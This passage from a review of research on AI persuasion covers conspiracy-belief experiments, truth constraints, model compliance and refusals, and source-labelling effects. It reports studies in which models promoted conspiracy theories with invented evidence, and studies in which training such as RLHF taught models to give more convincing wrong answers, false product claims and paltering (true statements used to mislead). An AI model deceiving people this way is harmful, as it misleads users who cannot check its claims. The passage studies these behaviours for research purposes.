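Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, which was large and appeared in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok in August were less than one percentage point, smaller than the standard errors of the estimates.

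To see which tactics went with persuasion, they also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 for how prominently the AI used each of ten strategies. Use of explicit sources, evidence and numbers had no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when given only the basic instruction. However, an AI is more likely to make such a suggestion to someone who is already being persuaded, so the calls to action may be partly a result of persuasion.

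The ratings also measure how prominent the evidence is, not the number of claims. The newer models may supply plenty of facts without being asked, in which case most of the conversations would have had enough evidence and the differences between them would matter less. So these experiments don't show that facts are unimportant, but they do show that telling a model to supply more facts doesn't dependably make it more persuasive, and that Hackenburg's 2.3-point gain may not apply to other models.

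Chen and colleagues also object to experiments that forbid the AI to use facts, as the election study did. A model under that restriction may argue badly in general, so a drop in persuasion doesn't prove that the missing facts were responsible. The objection also applies to *Just the facts*, because a chatbot trying to refute a conspiracy theory without mentioning any evidence might sound evasive, as a person would. The objection applies less to the versions of that experiment in which the AI only informed people, because those versions removed the attempt to persuade rather than the facts, and people still changed their minds.

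Based on these experiments, relevant evidence is probably necessary for arguing people out of a conspiracy theory and probably helps a good deal in politics. Each additional fact probably doesn't add a fixed amount of persuasion. None of the experiments varied the number of claims while keeping the length and speed of the messages the same.

### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

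Conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months, but political attitudes drifted back.

| Study | Immediate effect | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 16.8 points | Almost all of it after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political attitudes | about 9 points | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidate preference | almost 4 points | About a third after one month |
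| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Costello and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people thought carefully about the evidence, since psychologists expect careful thought to produce longer-lasting changes. But the political chatbots relied on information too, and their effects faded. A likelier explanation for the difference is that people keep hearing arguments about immigration and taxes from both sides, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may not hear much more about it. None of these studies tested that explanation.

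The effect of human persuaders in the 2026 experiments also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than theirs, as it should have if the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them before they could think of objections. The fading therefore doesn't mean that the AI's persuasion was especially shallow.

The same researchers had an AI and 18 professional canvassers each try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

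We can't tell how much of this difference came from facts, because the researchers gave the AI only one strategy. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about, including emotional appeals and help planning what to do next, but some may just have given high marks to whoever convinced them. Facts may also matter less for actions than for attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that in the petition study, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

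About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

### Would anyone listen outside an experiment?

All these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a paid study. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people best may also be the hardest to get people to have. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed conspiracy theorists would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

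In the British study, reading a message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them about 9.0. If a campaign could get 100 people to read the message, it would need about 68 of them to have the conversation to achieve the same total change. Most people will at least glance at a short message, but probably far fewer than two-thirds would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a campaign's chatbot.

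Chatbots are cheap enough to make up for some of this. Simon cites an estimate from an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but not overwhelming, and it depends on how many people can be persuaded to start a conversation.

The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to win their attention first. These assistants don't normally have instructions to change anyone's vote, so the experimental effects may overstate their influence in any one conversation. But people use them repeatedly, and none of these experiments tested whether the effects add up across conversations.

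## Are false explanations as persuasive as true ones?

An AI can talk unsure people into a false claim about as well as it can talk them out of one. It is worse at misleading people who are already confident of the right answer, and much worse at misleading people if it has to argue accurately.

If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, as Mercier argues, true explanations should be more persuasive, because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. But people can rarely check what an AI tells them during a conversation, so a statement may only need to look like a fact. In that case invented evidence should work as well as real evidence, and it might work better, since a model that makes things up can choose whatever would be most convincing.

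The experiments on honest and deceptive explanations of headlines couldn't settle whether false explanations are as persuasive as true ones, because people's initial ratings left more room for one kind of explanation to change them than the other.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. They then talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

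The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and sceptics differ in more than their opinion of the theory. If an AI talked believers out of a theory more easily than it talked sceptics into one, the cause might be differences between the two groups rather than the arguments. Unsure people can also become either more or less convinced. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

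Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Average belief started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for promotion. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, and the safeguards made little difference. The model promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief rose by 11.9 points with promotion and fell by 12.9 with debunking.

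These results make it unlikely that the truth has a large average advantage among unsure people. They are slightly less precise than they look, because there was no comparison group that talked about something else. If everyone's belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, promotion was 2 points further ahead of debunking than the figures suggest.

Debunking produced more very large changes than promotion. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs. Part of the gap may arise because the scale stops at 100. Someone who starts at 55 can fall 40 points by moving to 15, but has to reach 95 to rise as far, and someone who starts above 60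 can't rise 40 points.

People rated the AI more favorably when it was misleading them. In Study 1, they rated the promoting AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also rated it higher for telling them something new (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after promotion. Study 2 had similar results. People may have rated the promoting AI higher because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them, and because most people have already heard the official account of the moon landings.

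The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its pooled analysis of all four studies shows higher ratings for the debunking AI, but the abstract and discussion state the opposite. The pooled result could be right only if people in the last two studies strongly preferred the debunking AI, and the paper describes no such reversal from Studies 1 and 2. The separate results from those first two studies are safer to rely on.

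### When the truth does have an advantage

Whether an explanation is true may have the least effect on how well it persuades people who are unsure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in most conversations GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, who argued for an assigned answer that could be right or wrong.

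People who had seen the adviser's earlier answers might accept or reject its advice because of its record. The researchers therefore pooled the conversations in which an adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Where the AI disagreed with the participant, it won them over in 81% of cases when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The size of this advantage depended on how confident the person was:

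| Person's confidence in their first answer | Person wrong, AI argues for the right answer | Person right, AI argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% persuaded | 82% persuaded |
| 90% | 77% persuaded | 60% persuaded |

The figures in the table are estimates from a regression that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, but the pattern makes sense. People who are confidently right often know something that contradicts the AI's argument, while people who are guessing don't. The pattern also fits the conspiracy experiments, where the researchers had screened out anyone with a firm opinion. If it holds for conspiracy theories, it should be harder for an AI to talk a confident sceptic into one than a confident believer out of one. Nobody has yet tested both under the same conditions.

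Confidence gives people limited protection against false explanations. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The AI was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong only if it gave reasons, which people could test against what they knew. One experiment compared conversations with the AI to verdicts given without reasons. Among people who got no feedback on their answers, verdicts alone persuaded 25% of those who disagreed when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversations persuaded 81% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong.

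False reasons still persuaded more people than no reasons did. At the end of that experiment, the AI disputed the correct answer each person was most confident in. After a conversation with the AI, 42% of people gave up that answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only its verdict. So explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong, but they can also make wrong advice more dangerous.

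Jones and colleagues also had people play the adviser. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and only 33% when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. People did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected. Language models may be better at making a wrong answer sound convincing, but the experiment was too small to establish that arguing for the right answer helps human advisers more than AI ones.

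The AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. Some wrong answers were especially hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and models instructed to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations.

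People with money at stake also seem to resist false arguments better than true ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants for correct answers on a two-option quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
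| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, while its true arguments raised it by only 12.2 points. However, people working alone already got most questions right, so Claude had far more correct answers to overturn than errors to correct. On net, its true arguments removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while its false arguments removed about 22% of their correct answers. In a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the corresponding figures were 34% and 23%. True arguments were therefore more persuasive relative to the number of answers they could change, as the results on confidence would predict if people are usually more confident in their correct answers.

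People also grew more resistant to false arguments during the quiz. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to a right answer didn't clearly change. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the AI after noticing its mistakes. Jones and colleagues found little sign of such learning unless they told people the correct answers along the way, so the learning may depend on how easy the errors are to spot.

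### Can a correction undo the effect?

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers couldn't ethically leave people with beliefs that an AI had argued them into. After the final ratings, they told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then reviewed the earlier conversation with each person and rebutted the false claims in it.

In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points during the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

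This seems to contradict a good deal of psychology. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, students kept much of their belief about firefighters after learning that the case files were fake. More generally, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a "continued influence effect", in which false claims keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction, and even detailed corrections rarely remove their influence entirely.

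The two sets of results may be compatible. Anderson and colleagues only withdrew the evidence, whereas GPT-4o also gave people reasons to reject the claims, and an argument against a theory can push belief below its starting point even if part of the earlier effect survives. A better way to check for a surviving effect is to compare these people with those who heard only the case against their theory. In Study 1, people who heard only that case ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about 6 points lower than people who were first misled and then corrected. In Study 2, the gap was nearly 10 points. Some of the gap may be a lasting effect of the misleading conversation, or all of it may arise because rebutting particular claims lowers belief less than arguing against a whole theory.

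Conditions also favored the correction. It came within minutes, covered the specific claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the AI might have misled them. Nobody measured belief again later. The results show that such beliefs can be corrected, but not that they usually will be, since someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

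Study 3 tested a simple safeguard. The researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. A separate AI system with web access then checked its claims, as in the first two studies.

| | Belief when AI promoted the theory | Belief when AI argued against it | Promoting claims that were false | Debunking claims that were false |
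|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: told to be accurate | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the effect of promotion by about 60%, while debunking remained roughly as effective as before. This simple change gave the truth an advantage, but only because GPT-4o was fairly accurate at identifying which of its own claims were true.

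Part of the drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it began to set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, GPT-4o argued for the theory, but had only 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had in Study 2.

These figures imply that belief rose by about 7.8 points when the model followed its instructions. Weaker arguments therefore explain about 4 points of the 7.4-point drop between Studies 2 and 3, and refusals explain about 3. By this estimate, weaker arguments mattered at least as much as refusals, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals.

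The estimate is rough because GPT-4o probably refused most often when a theory was hardest to defend, leaving conversations about easier cases. Studies 2 and 3 also recruited their participants separately, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The comparison within Study 3 is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to the two sides at random. When they compared only conversations in which GPT-4o would have argued either side, debunking still had a larger effect than promotion, but by only 3.1 points, with an interval that almost reaches zero.

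### Misleading people with true statements

An AI that made few false claims still raised belief in false theories. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. The statement is accurate, but a customer will probably conclude that the fund is a good investment. An AI promoting a conspiracy theory can similarly pick out suggestive facts and omit the ordinary explanation for them.

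The most accurate conversations support this interpretation. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. These increases are close to each study's average for all promoting conversations, so the model didn't need many false claims to be persuasive. It might not have been able to defend every theory as accurately, though, because some have hardly any true details that look suspicious.

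Paltering is hard to catch because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find nothing wrong. The problem is in what the speaker left out, or in the step from the claims to the conclusion, as in the freeze-drying argument about vaccines. Even people looking for it have trouble agreeing. When Jones and colleagues had two researchers label the same conversations, the two agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category.

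Models that are allowed to lie seem to rarely mislead people with true statements alone. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. A rule against false statements may therefore prevent many lies but make the remaining deception harder to detect.

### Do newer models refuse?

Study 4 used four of the strongest models available at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them were about as willing as GPT-4o to promote a conspiracy theory, and they were more persuasive than GPT-4o whether they argued for or against one.

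| | Belief when promoting | Belief when debunking | Promoting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average across the three models, belief rose by 20.1 points and fell by 20.3, so neither side had an advantage. Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea that lying more makes an AI more convincing.

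GPT-5.2, by contrast, promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, also made the GPT-4o that complied 97% of the time in Study 2. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, but models don't automatically become resistant as they improve, since the other three were of the same generation. The study used one set of instructions and didn't try to get around GPT-5.2's refusals, so it can't show how well they would hold up against someone determined to bypass them.

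In an exploratory analysis of all four studies, people who said they trusted AI were more easily swayed by both its helpful and its deceptive explanations. Frequent users of AI were harder to sway, and political views made no clear difference.

### Private belief and public posts

False explanations had much less influence on what people were willing to say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory both before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers didn't ask anyone to publish the posts, since that would have spread conspiracy theories.

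After debunking, the share of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Gemini made no clear difference. Yet all three models had raised private belief by 16 points or more.

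In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. The ratio reported for the full sample is 28, mostly because GPT-5.2 argued against the theories it was supposed to promote.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. Someone who now gives a theory a 70% chance of being true may still not want to share it. Consistent with this, debunking had a larger effect on posts even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the AI's position.

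The posts were hypothetical, and people may be less cautious with friends than they say they would be in a study. People also act on beliefs they never post about, such as a belief that a vaccine is dangerous.

### Can training make errors more convincing?

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue. A model might also learn to give convincing wrong answers without anyone asking for them. Many companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people can't tell a convincing error from a correct answer, this training rewards both.

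*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of the time. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Paid evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other model wrote short programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

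RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to catch. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, and in some the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more believable invented statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

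A later examination of their code casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers never received the passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

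When Chandna and colleagues used full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model's scores no longer rose while its answers got worse. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' original human data still show that rewarding a model for plausibility alone produces more convincing errors, but not that RLHF does so when the scorer has enough information to recognise a correct answer.

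That condition often fails outside the laboratory, because people who rate a chatbot's answers may know no more about the subject than its other users. Liang and colleagues studied a simulated shop in which an assistant knew product details that the customer couldn't see. They compared small Llama models before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% of the time afterwards.

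The training also made paltering more common and more harmful. Before the training, paltering and unsupported claims reduced the value of the evaluators' purchases by similar amounts. Afterwards, the estimated reduction from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful kind of misleading language in the study. These estimates are less certain than the figures for outright false claims, because a language model did the labelling and human judges agreed with one another only slightly about which answers were misleading. The low agreement also helps explain the problem, since raters can't train a model to avoid paltering they don't recognise.

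## Does it matter that people think the source is an AI?

Telling people that a message comes from an AI rather than a human usually affects their beliefs much less than the message itself does, and it can make the message more or less persuasive. An AI label made a chatbot less persuasive about COVID-19 conspiracy theories and more persuasive about everyday opinions. In other experiments, the label made no clear difference.

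Researchers measure perceived authority by changing only the stated source of a text, so the result is always relative to another source. Suppose a paragraph on rent control moves readers 10 points when they think an economist wrote it and 8 points when they think an AI did. The economist then has 2 points more authority than the AI. If readers had moved 10 points in both cases, the AI might have as much authority as the economist, or neither might have any.

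In a conversation, the text can't be identical for everyone because the AI replies to what each person writes, so researchers keep the model and its instructions the same instead. The result then includes any effect the label has on how people behave.

### What people assume about machines

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of Expert Systems*, compared advice from a human with advice from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. People judged the expert system more objective and rational than the human, even though both gave the same arguments.

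Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

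In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. People revised their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from other people. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because these participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. People may expect machines to be nearly perfect, and so trust them too much until they see a mistake and too little afterwards.

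The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar describes a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic, in which people assume that a source has the typical qualities of machines, such as accuracy and neutrality. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, also describes a negative version, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions.

These assumptions may not fit chatbots well. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence for the machine heuristic comes from news recommendation systems, which don't hold conversations. People have also had several years to form opinions about chatbots in particular.

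### Experiments with labels

In early experiments, people often thought less of a message if they believed an AI had written it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one by Teigen and colleagues, in which people judged arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the supposed human was an expert. In another, by Böhm and colleagues, an AI label made the source seem less competent, but people rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

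People's opinions of a message may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes directly. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

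The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label lowered this effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8. The label could therefore have reduced the effect by up to about 30%, or not at all. The study's abstract says that the result held regardless of age, but older participants responded 3.1 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

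Several governments have considered laws requiring labels on AI-generated content. Gallegos and colleagues argue that the best comparison for such laws is between an AI label and no label, since human-written text would normally have none. The difference between the two was only 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. However, 31% of people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message, which would make a label's effect look smaller. The label also described the AI as an expert, which a legal notice probably wouldn't do.

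#### Conspiracy theories

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether debunking conversations work because people see an AI as impartial. Their 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against that belief for two rounds. Half of the participants thought they were talking to an AI and the other half to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

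Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The article doesn't give the size of the label's effect, but its other statistics imply that the effects of the two labels differed by at most about 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. This evidence is less strong than it looks, because the comparison removed six terms at once, covering the label, the style and their combinations. If each term contributed equally, the factor for each would be about 9.

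A bigger weakness is that the word "expert" didn't specify a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades through its facts and evidence, not through people's attitudes towards AI. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that facts persuade people about as well when the source is labelled an AI as when it is labelled an expert. The same facts might have persuaded people less if they had thought the source was ignorant.

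*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment, also reported in *Artificial Influence?*, that included a less impressive source. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone who had a conversation talked to GPT-4o, but they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The conversations changed beliefs under all three labels. The effect was larger when people thought the source was a human expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. ChatGPT's name apparently gave it little authority, although the supposed layperson's facts may also have been more impressive than people expected.

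#### A larger effect for health

Ballot and colleagues expected people to be more open to an AI than to a human, because losing an argument to a machine is less embarrassing. They recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each person believed. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student or a trainee journalist or social worker. To make the human identities believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

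Contrary to the prediction, confidence in the theory fell more with the human label than with the AI label. Compared with a conversation about the fire service, it fell 13.8 points more with the human label and 7.9 points more with the AI label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2).

Some of this gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. Sceptical people might be both more likely to see through the deception and harder to persuade, and the AI-label group still included such people. Including the 87 would have reduced the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all. The second case seems unlikely, since people in Boissin and colleagues' experiment who suspected an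 AI changed their beliefs about as much as those who didn't.

Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference accounted statistically for about two-thirds of the gap. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds might have rated whoever persuaded them more favorably. The chatbot's style may also have contributed to the gap. It wrote in the same human-like way under both labels, which made it less polite than usual, and people may not have liked that from an AI.

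### Do people argue less with an AI?

Labeling a source as an AI or a person can affect persuasion by changing what people do in the conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants thought they were chatting with either an AI or another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the opinion each person had given at the start.

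People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino thinks this is because people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance.

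The researchers tested this account by changing the conversation in three ways:

- They told people that the AI could change its mind. People then argued with it more, and its advantage shrank.
- They gave people the goal of persuading their partner, which had the same effect.
- They replaced the conversation with a one-way message that nobody could answer, and the AI label no longer helped.

Together, these results are good evidence that arguing back matters. Tomaino gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how much the AI label added.

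Arguing could plausibly protect a belief because it can lead people to come up with more arguments for their own side, such as "but it's easier to get motivated in the morning." Similarly, in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter experiment, students who had written their own explanation of a pattern found it harder to give up their belief in it.

Two other findings point the same way. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. This is only a correlation, and people who had lost a debate might have decided afterwards that their opponent was an AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages supposedly from an AI, and thought an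 AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

#### When people think the AI is biased

If an AI persuades partly because it seems neutral, warning people that it isn't should make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about an issue, such as whether rent control works. They all knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

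On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning. That warning removed 28% of the effect (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest warning.

People who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of simply dismissing the AI. This fits Tomaino's account, in which arguing back makes people harder to persuade, although the warning could have reduced trust and increased arguing separately.

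A milder message about bias in general and AI companies' efforts to correct it did not weaken persuasion as much as the partisan warnings did. General distrust of AI may also do little to reduce a particular message's influence. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought its author was an AI or a human. A warning about AI-generated information reduced people's trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

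### Authority from a conversational manner

The way a chatbot talks can make people forget what they dislike about machines. Liao and Sundar had 477 people each send one of several prepared questions to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It always gave a wrong answer, such as suggesting that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people got a more conversational version of the assistant than others.

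People put more trust in the more conversational version. Liao and Sundar's analysis suggests that its manner made the negative machine heuristic less active, so people thought less about what machines can't do. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Sundar adds that such answers seem tailored to the person's exact question.

Liao and Sundar asked how credible people found the assistant and its information. Yazan and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, and found that a warm tone made a chatbot no more persuasive. These results seem to conflict, but a pleasant manner may improve people's opinion of a chatbot more than it changes their beliefs.

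The experiment also tested ways to restore doubt. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could not continue until they clicked a button that checked the answer, and a third could choose whether to click it. The remaining participants had no way to check.

The icon alone did not help; only people who clicked a button found the information less credible. McVerry reports that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option. People who chose to click may have been suspicious already, but this isn't a problem for the group in which everyone had to click. Since every answer was wrong, we can't tell from this experiment whether checking improves discernment or just makes people doubt everything. A tool that both confirmed correct answers and exposed false ones should do better than one that only created doubt.

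### Why do the results differ?

The experiments with conversations or messages differ in their topics and in who the supposed human was:

| | Supposed human | Topic | Effect of the AI label compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | New policy proposals | No clear difference |
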